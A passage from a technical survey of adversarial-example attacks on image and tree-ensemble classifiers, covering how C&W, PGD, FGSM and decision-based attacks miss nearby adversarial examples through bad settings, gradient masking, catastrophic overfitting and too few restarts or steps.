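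Zhang and Yu later used Bayesian optimisation more directly. Their BO-DBA has no local walk. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the boundary distances measured so far and uses the model to choose the next direction. This works only in a space of few dimensions, so BO-DBA searches over fewer than a hundred numbers, which a generator turns into a patterned change to the whole image. On ImageNet classifiers, which label ordinary photographs, it needed under 200 queries to reach a distance for which earlier decision-based attacks needed over 15,000. This shows that the attack is fast, not that it finds the nearest boundary point, which need not lie in any direction the generator can produce. If a search were limited to combinations of 100 random directions in a 224-by-224 colour image, the √(n/m) estimate of Fawzi and colleagues would put the nearest boundary point it could reach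 about 39 times as far away as the true minimum. Patterned directions should do much better than random ones, but they are not guaranteed to come close to the minimum.

### Penalty or boundary

Xiao and colleagues also added a pool of 50 starts to C&W, with the penalty constant c fixed at 0.2. The mean L2 distance fell from 0.96 to 0.91 on MNIST and from 0.12 to 0.10 on CIFAR-10. Plain C&W had therefore overstated the distance to the boundary by at least 5% on MNIST and roughly 20% on CIFAR-10, though rounding makes the second percentage imprecise. The claim about gradients would also cover FGSM and PGD, but C&W was the only gradient attack they tested.

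C&W may have found a larger distance because of the penalty weight c rather than the boundary. Even when Carlini and Wagner searched for c on each image, 30% of the distances were more than 5% above the best they found with any c. On the digit with 400 starts, the best C&W distance was less than 4% larger than the best Sign-OPT distance, so an imperfect choice of c could explain the whole gap.

A fixed c is a greater handicap. For a linear margin that starts at m₀, with the boundary at distance d, the smallest c that works (2m₀/‖a‖² in the earlier formula) equals

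2d²/m₀.

With the same margin at the input, the right c grows with the square of the distance. The typical distance was 0.96 on MNIST and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, a factor of eight, so the right c would be 64 times smaller on CIFAR-10. The two networks' margins surely differ, and neither network is linear, but it would be a coincidence if c = 0.2 suited both. If it suited MNIST, it was probably much too large for CIFAR-10, where the pool brought the larger relative gain.

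Cheng and colleagues had already raised this problem in their OPT-attack paper. The Boundary Attack paper had reported distances similar to C&W's for its method, an early decision-based attack that walks randomly along the boundary. Cheng and colleagues attributed the similarity to running C&W with a single c for every image. When they searched for c on each image, C&W reached a mean distance of 0.101 on CIFAR-10, while the Boundary Attack reached 0.150 after 220,000 queries.

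| C&W run | MNIST, mean L2 | CIFAR-10, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (OPT-attack), c searched for each image | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Cheng and colleagues (Sign-OPT), baseline | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Xiao and colleagues, plain, c = 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Xiao and colleagues, pool of 50 starts, c = 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Searching over c without a pool gives a mean distance of 0.10 on CIFAR-10, the same as using the pool with c fixed, but on MNIST it gives the highest figure in the column. These averages are hard to compare closely because they come from different sets of images. The two OPT papers each drew 100 images at random, which alone could move a mean by several percent. That seems unlikely to explain the jump from 0.10 to 0.25, because both papers took their network design from Carlini and Wagner and reached the same accuracy of 82.5%. On CIFAR-10, how one runs C&W appears to matter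 more than the gain from 50 starts. This also casts doubt on one of the more striking results for Sign-OPT, a mean distance on CIFAR-10 of 0.13 against 0.25 for C&W, since a well-tuned C&W reaches 0.10.

So the pool's gain on CIFAR-10 may largely be a correction for a badly chosen c, and the 5% gain on MNIST is more likely to be an effect of the boundary. A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. It would start C&W at the adversarial example that Sign-OPT found at distance 1.36 and try several values of c. If C&W stayed there or moved closer to the original image for some c, that example would lie in a basin that none of the 400 random starts had entered. If it moved out to 1.41 for every c, the attack itself would be the cause of the miss. The warning about agreement between runs holds in either case, because a shared bad setting makes 400 runs agree just as well as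 a shared basin does.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also write, in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, that attacks which search the input space, for example by gradient descent, may miss adversarial examples because the problem is not convex. Their attack searches over the on-off patterns of the network's units instead, and is meant for inputs on which every existing attack has failed. A ReLU network is linear within one pattern, so the difficulty is finding the right pattern rather than the right starting point.

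### Boosted trees, where the boundary really is stepped

Sign-OPT also works on models that have no useful gradient, and Xiao and colleagues included one kind, boosted decision trees. A decision tree compares a few input values with fixed thresholds, one after another, and returns a number that depends only on the results. A boosted model adds up the numbers from many trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The thresholds divide the input space into boxes. The model's output is constant inside each box and jumps at the walls, so the gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. The decision boundary consists of flat faces, each perpendicular to one of the input axes.

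The end points varied far more here. Walks on a boosted model ended at distances from 0.5 to 1.5, so an unlucky start could triple the estimated distance. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with 28 features and two classes, the pool cut the mean distortion by 39%, from 0.169 to 0.103.

A staircase-shaped boundary in the plane shows why. The input is at the origin, and the model misclassifies every point that lies both above and to the right of at least one of the corners (1, 3), (1.8, 1.8) and (3, 1). The outer corners are 3.16 away from the input, and the middle one is 2.55 away. An attack that follows the boundary from (1, 3) to the middle corner has to pass through (1.8, 3), which is 3.50 from the input. If it accepts only steps that reduce the distance, it stays at (1, 3). Each corner is a local minimum of the distance, and rounding the corners slightly would not change that, so the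 attack gets stuck because of the steps in the boundary, not because the corners are sharp.

In this example, the distance to the boundary along a ray, g, has no jumps and rises gradually to 3.50 between the corners. Cheng and colleagues stress this advantage of their formulation and illustrate it with a boosted-tree model, where g is continuous even though the model's output is not, so a search can descend it. But a continuous g can still have several minima. In their test on MNIST trees, OPT-attack made little further progress after about 12,000 queries. Its mean distance was 0.558 at that point and 0.551 after 32,000 queries.

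For tree ensembles, an exact solver can find the true minimum distance, which shows how far from the optimum an attack stopped, though it can take minutes or longer per input on large models. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) compared several attacks with such a solver. On an ordinary boosted model for MNIST, the exact mean L2 distance was 0.043, while Sign-OPT averaged 1.20, about 28 times as far. On a model trained to be robust, the exact mean was 0.670 and Sign-OPT averaged 3.08, 4.6 times as far. A single-run estimate from Sign-OPT would make the ordinary model look more robust than the robust one really is.

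Zhang and colleagues explain the failure with a drawing of three trees, in which the walk gets stuck because it can continue along the boundary only through a corner farther from the input. Their own attack treats two boxes as neighbours if they differ in the output of a single tree, even if the path between them passes farther from the input. At each step, it moves to the closest misclassified neighbour it finds. On the ordinary MNIST model, this reduced the mean to 0.072, within a factor of 1.7 of the exact minimum, in about a quarter of a second per digit. Changing the step gave a much larger improvement here than the 39% from a pool of walks on HIGGS, though the models differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

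Even that attack's result depends on where it starts. Pigmans (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, ran it from 1,000 random starting points on each of the first 100 test inputs in nine datasets, and compared the L∞ distances it found with the exact minima. On a four-tree model for breast-cancer data, the attack found the minimum distance from every start for most inputs. On the 400-tree MNIST model, for most digits, none of the 1,000 starts reached the minimum. The distances found for a single digit could differ by as much as 0.8, where the full range of a pixel's value is 1.

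Pigmans also looked for better starting points than random ones, as BOSH does with its Parzen estimator. Changing the random distribution improved results by 5 to 7% on some groups of inputs, but didn't help on other inputs for the same model. Starting points that had worked for similar inputs did as well as random ones or slightly better, if the attack could try enough of them. BOSH has an easier task because it learns from walks on the same input, and its gain on HIGGS suggests that good starting points there are not scattered entirely at random.

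## One-step attacks on networks trained against them

FGSM is the easiest of the three attacks to mislead because it computes a single gradient and extrapolates it over the whole distance ε. If s is the vector of signs it steps along, and the loss is smooth, the loss at the end of the step is roughly

L(x + εs) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. FGSM ignores the last term, which grows with the square of ε. PGD ignores it as well, but for a step a quarter as long the term is one sixteenth as large, and the next gradient takes account of how the loss has bent in the meantime. The Carlini-Wagner attack recomputes the gradient thousands of times.

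The ignored term matters most when a network trains on examples generated by FGSM. This training lowers the loss at x + εs, either by making the network robust or by making the ignored term so negative that FGSM's step ends at a point that doesn't fool the network.

### Training that weakens the attack

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) call the second outcome a degenerate minimum of the training problem. They looked for it in an Inception v3 image classifier that Kurakin and co-workers had trained on ImageNet against one-step attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 16/256. These attacks used a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

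One such step reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the trained network. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one. The gradient's average norm was larger in the trained network (0.17, against 0.10 in the ordinary one), so the gradient had not vanished, but it pointed in a poor direction. Plots of the loss around individual images showed it bending sharply close to the image, so the slope there was a poor guide to the loss farther out. Tramèr and colleagues call this neighbourhood "non-smooth", meaning that the loss bends sharply, not that it has a kink. This bending occurs near the image, and the decision boundary may be farther away.

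If the gradient is misleading only very close to the image, an attack should do better by moving away before it computes one. Their randomised version first shifts every pixel value by α, up or down at random, and then takes a signed step of ε − α along the gradient at the new point. With α = ε/2 it gave these error rates on ImageNet:

| Network | No attack | One step | Random shift, then one step | Two gradient steps |
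|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained against one step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained against one step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 is almost as accurate under the one-step attack as without an attack. Adding a random shift before the step more than doubles its error rate and requires no extra gradient computation. In a linear model, the shift would weaken the attack, because it would barely change the logits and the signed step would raise the loss by only (ε − α)‖g‖₁, half of what plain FGSM achieves. So the gain has to come from a better gradient at the shifted point. The ordinary networks show a smaller gain, which suggests that the gradient at the image is somewhat unrepresentative even without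 adversarial training.

On the trained Inception v3, the random shift even beat an attack with two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On the trained Inception ResNet, though, the two gradient steps did better.

An attacker can also avoid a bad gradient by computing the perturbation on a different network. One-step perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed on Inception v3 itself. With a single step, an attacker without access to the weights therefore did better than one with access.

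Training against the randomised attack didn't fix the problem. On MNIST, the trained network classified over 90% of the randomised attack's images correctly but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, likewise found that adding a random step to FGSM does not prevent the sudden failure that later researchers encountered.

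### Catastrophic overfitting

That failure became important because one-step training takes little compute. PGD with seven steps needs seven gradients for every training image, and researchers found around 2019 and 2020 that one-step training could give nearly the same robustness, at least for a while. Then, in what is called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero, often within one pass through the data, while accuracy against FGSM rises.

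In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with FGSM, 50-step PGD from ten random starts, and AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from a random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| One step, with three points checked along it | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
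| PGD with seven steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The first network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images it classified correctly, its accuracy was 84.4%, so FGSM hardly ever caused an error. The other 10.7 points came from images that the network got wrong until FGSM altered them, which were about two thirds of its mistakes. This can happen because FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about the label.

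To find out what had changed, Kim and colleagues followed the straight line from an image to its FGSM example. Before the collapse the network classified the whole line correctly. Afterwards it was still correct at both ends, but a stretch in between had changed class. They call this decision boundary distortion and measure it as a share of images. Among those that the network classifies correctly both before and after FGSM, they count the ones for which

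f(x + k·ε·sign(∇ₓL)) ≠ y for some k between 0 and 1,

testing 100 values of k per image. In one long run this share rose at epoch 22, just when accuracy against PGD collapsed. It fell back to zero around epoch 45, and accuracy recovered. After epoch 72 both went wrong again, this time for good. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also shows such a stretch in a network trained with FGSM.

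*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) similarly reports that the final perturbations found by a multi-step attack become much smaller as the collapse sets in.

### One ray with numbers

Measure distance t along the FGSM direction in units of 1/255, let ε = 8, and suppose the margin along this ray is

m(t) = (t − 3)(t − 7)/10.

| t | Margin | Margin predicted from the slope at t = 0 |
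|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| 6 | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −5.9 |

The slope at the image is −1, so FGSM's extrapolation gives a margin of −5.9 after the full step of 8. The actual margin there is 0.5, and the network still classifies the image correctly. Any step longer than 3 and shorter than 7 would have succeeded. The boundary is therefore 3 away in this direction, but someone who tested only the full step would conclude that it is more than 8 away.

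PGD with steps of 2 moves to 2 and then to 4, where the network already misclassifies the input. It continues to 6, where the margin rises with t, so the next step goes back to 4. It then alternates between 4 and 6, both of which are adversarial examples.

FGSM overshoots the margin's only local minimum between t = −8 and t = 8, which is at t = 5 and is also the global minimum over that range. The margin falls as one moves back towards the image, so one more gradient and a step of 2 would produce an adversarial example. FGSM is therefore not stuck at a local optimum, unlike in the three-class example, where FGSM and PGD both ended at a true local maximum of the loss within the ball and further steps were useless. As in that example, the boundary can be two parallel planes, here at t = 3 and t = 7 with misclassified inputs between them, so this failure doesn't require a kink or curvature either.

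Checking a few points along the ray is enough to find the slab. During training, Kim and colleagues therefore test c evenly spaced points along the step and train on the nearest one that the network misclassifies. With c = 3 the collapse disappeared, as the middle row of their results shows, and training took about a third of the computation of seven-step PGD training. Ordinary one-step training with the same average perturbation size at each epoch still collapsed, so smaller perturbations alone do not explain the improvement. The length has to suit each image. The resulting network is still about seven points less robust than the one trained with seven-step PGD, so checking the ray does not replace a search over directions.

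### Direction as well as length

Newer measurements suggest that the fixed length of the step, which Kim and colleagues blame instead of its direction, is not the whole explanation. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, the value expected for unrelated directions.

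A weak version of PGD, with three steps of 2/255, also failed. It left the collapsed network with an accuracy of 86%, although ten steps defeated it. In the one-ray example, three such steps end at t = 6 and succeed, so the early gradients on Pan's network must lead the attack in an unhelpful direction, and shortening the step isn't always enough. Pan suggests that large margins flatten the loss and make short attacks stall, but presents this only as a sketch. This explanation fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' observation that the squared norm of the gradient rose as much as 35-fold during a collapse.

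Pan's better-supported finding is that the training loss barely changes as the network loses its robustness. A running average of the weights kept its robustness at 44 to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan moved in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, recomputing the FGSM examples along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69 to 77% of its robustness. Training on FGSM examples therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards robust ones. The collapsed weights are the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described.

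The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy against PGD drops more than eight points below its best. Combined with a modified one-step loss, this reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 50.49% from PGD training with weight averaging, with about half the computation. None of the four runs collapsed, but Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. In another run, validation accuracy against ten-step PGD stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared, so even a multi-step attack can miss the collapse.

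Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, in which a planted pattern triggers a particular prediction. They report patterns that work across images and distinguish the classes. This would explain why FGSM corrected so many mistakes in Kim and colleagues' network, because the perturbation itself would act as a label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network also loses almost all the features that several classes share. The two accounts are compatible, since shared features are less useful when the perturbation indicates the class, but neither establishes which change comes first.

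### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

All these networks show gradient masking, as the defensively distilled ones did. Masking always depends on the attack. Because of masking, FGSM and three-step PGD fail against a collapsed network, but a longer PGD run succeeds.

In the cases so far, masking arose during training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design makes masking inevitable. Some of these defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. Some add randomness, which makes a single gradient unreliable, and others run such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new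 attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. The encoding is a step function, much like the boosted trees in the BOSH experiment. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards as usual but replaced the step function with a ramp when they computed gradients. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the published 80% to 30%, below the 47% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which uses no encoding. Another defence switches off units at random, and its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients before each step reduced its accuracy to zero.

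Athalye and colleagues also list signs of masking that an evaluator can check:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the weights do better than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger radius does not raise the success rate.
- Attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the change.

Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not catch every case. After catastrophic overfitting, for example, a collapsed network passes the test that compares one-step with iterative attacks, because PGD does far better than FGSM. The radius test would catch the one-ray example, where FGSM succeeds at ε = 5 and fails at ε = 8. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network passed all the tests, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed robustness.

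### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Masking can also misdirect a long PGD run. Zou, Singelée and colleagues trained image classifiers by trial and error in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026). For each image, the program picks a class, half the time uniformly at random and otherwise according to the network's probabilities. If the class is right, an update makes it more probable; otherwise the image contributes nothing. On average, this is ordinary cross-entropy training with each image weighted in proportion to the chance of picking its true class.

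On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under a 250-step L2 attack, compared with 5.00% for the same design with ordinary supervised training. Other attacks gave a very different result.

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD, radius 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| L2 PGD, radius 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| L∞ PGD, radius 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
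| L∞ PGD, radius 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 11.96% |
| L2 perturbations made on the supervised network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The robustness disappears when an attack doesn't use the network's own gradients. Square Attack, a random search that ignores gradients, works equally well on both networks, and perturbations copied from the supervised network work almost unchanged on the other one. Zou and colleagues also conclude that this training makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but does not remove them.

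A comparison of the two norms shows how large the error is. A change of at most 16/255 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has an L2 norm of at most

(16/255) · √3072 ≈ 3.48.

Every change allowed in the L∞ attack lies inside the L2 ball of radius 3.5. The network's accuracy under that attack was 4.18%, so its true robust accuracy in the L2 ball can be no higher. Its accuracy under L2 PGD was 65.52%, and at least 61 percentage points of that come from L2 PGD missing adversarial examples that exist. L2 PGD was also too weak on the supervised network, where accuracy under the attack was 14.26% but true robust accuracy is at most 0.29%.

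Zou and colleagues attribute the resistance to small gradients that keep changing direction. The changing direction is the more convincing part of this explanation, because their L2 attack scales every gradient to a fixed length before it steps, so a small gradient doesn't shorten the step. Consecutive gradients had a cosine of about 0.8 on the supervised network and about −0.2 on the network trained with reinforcement learning, where successive steps therefore partly cancelled. An attack that jumps back and forth across a ridge would show the same pattern, and smaller steps might then help. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning itself is responsible, since that network trained for 2,000 epochs and the supervised one for 100.

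The gain from combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training looks more real. The combined network kept 32.41% accuracy under Square Attack, against 19.55% for supervised adversarial training, and 38.49% against 25.08% under L∞ PGD at 8/255. Its L2 result is still badly inflated. L2 PGD at radius 7.0 left 48.63% accuracy, but L∞ PGD at 16/255, whose perturbations all fall well within that radius, left 8.49%. The supervised baseline is also weak, since it was trained against FGSM at only 3/255. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the combined network's advantage under Square Attack shrank to about one percentage point, and the supervised network was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack.

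## Restarting PGD from many random points

Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack from several random points to keep it from getting stuck in a local minimum. They chose these points from a ball around the original input, with a radius equal to the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far. Any closer example must lie inside that ball, which shrinks as the attack finds closer examples.

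These starts vary less than they seem to in a space of many dimensions. Half the volume of a 784-dimensional ball lies within 0.1% of its surface, so a typical start is almost exactly as far from the image as the best adversarial example. But the boundary is usually tens of times farther away in a random direction, so the model nearly always still classifies the start correctly. The attack's distance term then pulls each pixel back to its original value unless the penalty holds it in place, which removes most of the random displacement. This may partly explain why the 400 C&W runs on one digit ended so close together.

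### A hundred thousand starts per image

PGD has no distance term. Mądry and colleagues used restarts to study how its end points are distributed. They took five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball around each, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. They did this on a normally trained network and on one trained against PGD.

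For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow peak with no outliers. The peak lay at a much lower loss on the adversarially trained networks. The end points, however, were far apart. Their L2 distances from each other were close to what one expects for two random points in the ball, which for ε = 0.3 and 784 pixels, ignoring the limits on pixel values, is about

ε√(2n/3) ≈ 6.9.

Seen from the original image, the angle between two end points was close to 90°.

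Mądry and colleagues concluded that the ball contains many separate local maxima with nearly the same loss. The distances and angles between the endpoints of different runs would not prove this on their own. In the three-class example where only one pixel matters, PGD changes that pixel and leaves the other 783 at their random starting values. Two runs then end as far apart as random points, at an angle of nearly 90°, even if both have reached the same flat maximum.

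Measuring the loss along the straight line between two end points gives better evidence of separate maxima. The loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, although it stayed well above the loss at a random point. A flat maximum would have no such dip. But a curved path between the two points might avoid the dip, so the number of separate maxima remains uncertain.

Some of the adversarial changes they found even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so PGD had reached points that a single step along that gradient would move away from.

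### What equal losses leave open

Mądry and colleagues infer from the narrow peaks that PGD finds nearly the highest loss that any attack using only gradients (a first-order attack) can find. They present this as a conjecture and acknowledge that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist. They argue that gradient methods would hardly ever find these maxima, and they liken considering only first-order attacks to cryptographers' assumption that an adversary has limited computing power.

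The inference has held up well for their MNIST network under the L∞ norm. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start, 90.4% with 20 starts, and 89.3% with 20 starts of 100 steps each. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites a later attack that lowered it only to 88.79%. Still, the 2.8-point drop from using 20 starts means that the single run missed adversarial examples for hundreds of the 10,000 test digits. When an image is close to being misclassified, a small difference in loss can determine whether the attack succeeds.

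*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) disagrees, arguing that this network's gradients mislead PGD. It says FGSM and its iterated version do better because they ignore the gradient's size. But Mądry and colleagues' PGD also takes signed steps, and at ε = 0.3 it reduced the network's accuracy more than FGSM did, which left it at 95.6%. The objection therefore seems to apply to a different form of PGD.

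As with the 400 C&W runs, agreement among the PGD runs cannot rule out a small basin of attraction. However, 100,000 runs have at least a 95% chance of finding any basin that contains more than about 3 in 100,000 starting points. In the L∞ version of the three-class example, about three starts in a million succeed under cross-entropy, so all 100,000 runs would miss the adversarial example roughly three times in four.

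The experiment also used a single radius for each dataset. PGD with ε = 0.3 fools an ordinary MNIST network on practically every image, and we cannot tell from nearly equal losses at that radius whether the closest adversarial example is at 0.25 or 0.05.

Networks with similar losses can also differ in robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded PGD runs on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracy had similar average losses throughout the attack. The number of steps before the first misclassification distinguished them better. This is a small study of one network design, but the result is unsurprising because average loss does not measure how many images have crossed the boundary.

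### Forty restarts with the same blind spot

The inference was much less reliable when the norm changed. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network with L2 PGD and found that it was still quite accurate at a radius of 4.5. Schott and colleagues then attacked the network with a range of methods, including decision-based ones, and found L2 adversarial examples as close to the original images as those for undefended networks.

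*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) explains the difference. In its experiments, a network of the same design, also trained against L∞ PGD, kept high accuracy under L2 PGD with 100 steps and 40 restarts. But its accuracy was only 11.3% at radius 2 when each image was scored against the most successful of several attacks, including a decision-based one.

The cause lies in the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues had noticed that their network used only three of that layer's 32 filters, and that each of the three simply applied a threshold to the image:

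ReLU(αx − β), with α and β constant.

A pixel below the threshold β/α has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and if the threshold is 0.3, an L∞ attack with ε = 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel above the threshold. An L2 attack with radius 2 can turn four black pixels completely white, but their gradients are zero even when this would help the attack.

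Random restarts hardly help. A change of length 2 spread randomly over 784 pixels alters each by about 2/28 ≈ 0.07, and a black pixel would need a change 4.2 times that size to pass a threshold of 0.3. Only about one start in a hundred would lift even a single pixel above the threshold, so nearly all runs cross the same flat region of the loss. The runs agree because none of them provides any information about the black pixels. A decision-based attack works here because it doesn't need a gradient and starts from a misclassified image, where the pixels that matter have already changed.

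*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same pattern in its L∞-trained MNIST network, which resisted gradient attacks but not decision-based ones. It also warns that the number of threshold filters does not reliably predict gradient masking. The threshold explanation is convincing for this kind of network, but counting the filters cannot replace running a decision-based attack.

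### Logit pairing

Restarts can also reveal a large error. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to a pair of images. In the main version, the pair is an image and its attacked copy, and they reported that accuracy under PGD on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. Two other versions take less computation because they don't use attacked images. Clean logit pairing compares the logits of two ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

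In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with the methods that take less compute and attacked them with increasingly thorough versions of PGD. On 1,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.3, accuracy fell as follows.

| Training | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
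|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first drop in accuracy comes from more and larger steps, and the second from restarts alone. For 34% of the images, one long run failed on the logit-squeezing network, but at least one of 10,000 runs succeeded. The chance that a run succeeds differs greatly between images. If it were the same for all the vulnerable images, five starts would already have brought accuracy down to about 6%. On the clean-pairing network, histograms of the final losses for individual digits include some where few starts reach a high loss. The thorough attack takes up to two million gradient steps per image, compared with 40 for the first attack.

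Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss on planes through an image along two random directions. For the logit-pairing networks, these plots often show many local maxima, where PGD can get stuck. However, the plots are unreliable evidence on their own. A network trained with adversarial logit pairing had a local maximum at the image itself, which suggests PGD would get stuck there, yet the network kept 88.9% accuracy against the most thorough attack. The plots also show the loss rather than the decision boundary, so they do not establish whether the boundary has an unusual shape.

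The SPSA attack estimates slopes by comparing the loss at randomly changed inputs. In a single run, it left the logit-squeezing network at 54.1% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for one long PGD run. Avoiding the network's own gradients therefore doesn't solve the problem if the attack still climbs the same uneven loss surface.

Restarts mattered less on CIFAR-10. With ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 400 and doubling the step size reduced the logit-squeezing network's accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0%. Running this attack from 100 starting points reduced it further to 1.7%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 16.0% to 7.6% with the longer attack, and to 6.7% with restarts. On a smaller version of ImageNet, with each attack aimed at a random class, the same changes reduced the accuracy of a model released by Kannan and colleagues from 31.8% to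 10.0% and then to 3.6%.

### Restarts do not replace steps

Restarting PGD from new random points does not help if every run stops too early. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a linear classifier added on top. They ran PGD with five restarts for each of two step sizes, first with 10 steps and then with 200. With 200 steps, the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack was at least 20 percentage points lower for 17 of the 42 networks. It fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only two points for DINO ViT-S/16.

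Survival after 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse, as its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. A much better predictor was how much more ten-step PGD lowered the margin than a single step did, relative to the drop that the gradient at the image predicts (correlation 0.811). This extra drop comes mostly from movement away from the original gradient direction. A PGD run that lowers the margin a lot by turning in its first ten steps is likely to lower it further later. Four adversarially trained networks lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, mainly because their margins were so large at this small radius.

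Agreement between runs is also uninformative if the runs are identical. *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (Goyal and Chaudhari, 2026) recommends several rounds of an attack that halves its step size at each step. In the paper's algorithm, every round starts from the original image and takes the same first step, so all rounds give the same answer unless the program adds randomness elsewhere.

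### A proof that PGD reaches a local maximum

Experiments alone cannot show that a run has reached a maximum rather than a place where progress is merely slow. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that it does in one simple case. Their network has d inputs, one hidden layer of m units and a single output,

f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ ln(1 + exp(wᵣ · x)),

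and the attack maximises the squared error (y − f(x + δ))² within an L2 ball. It starts from a random point and follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. With high probability, a walk with step size η comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum after at most about 1/η² steps, up to a constant factor.

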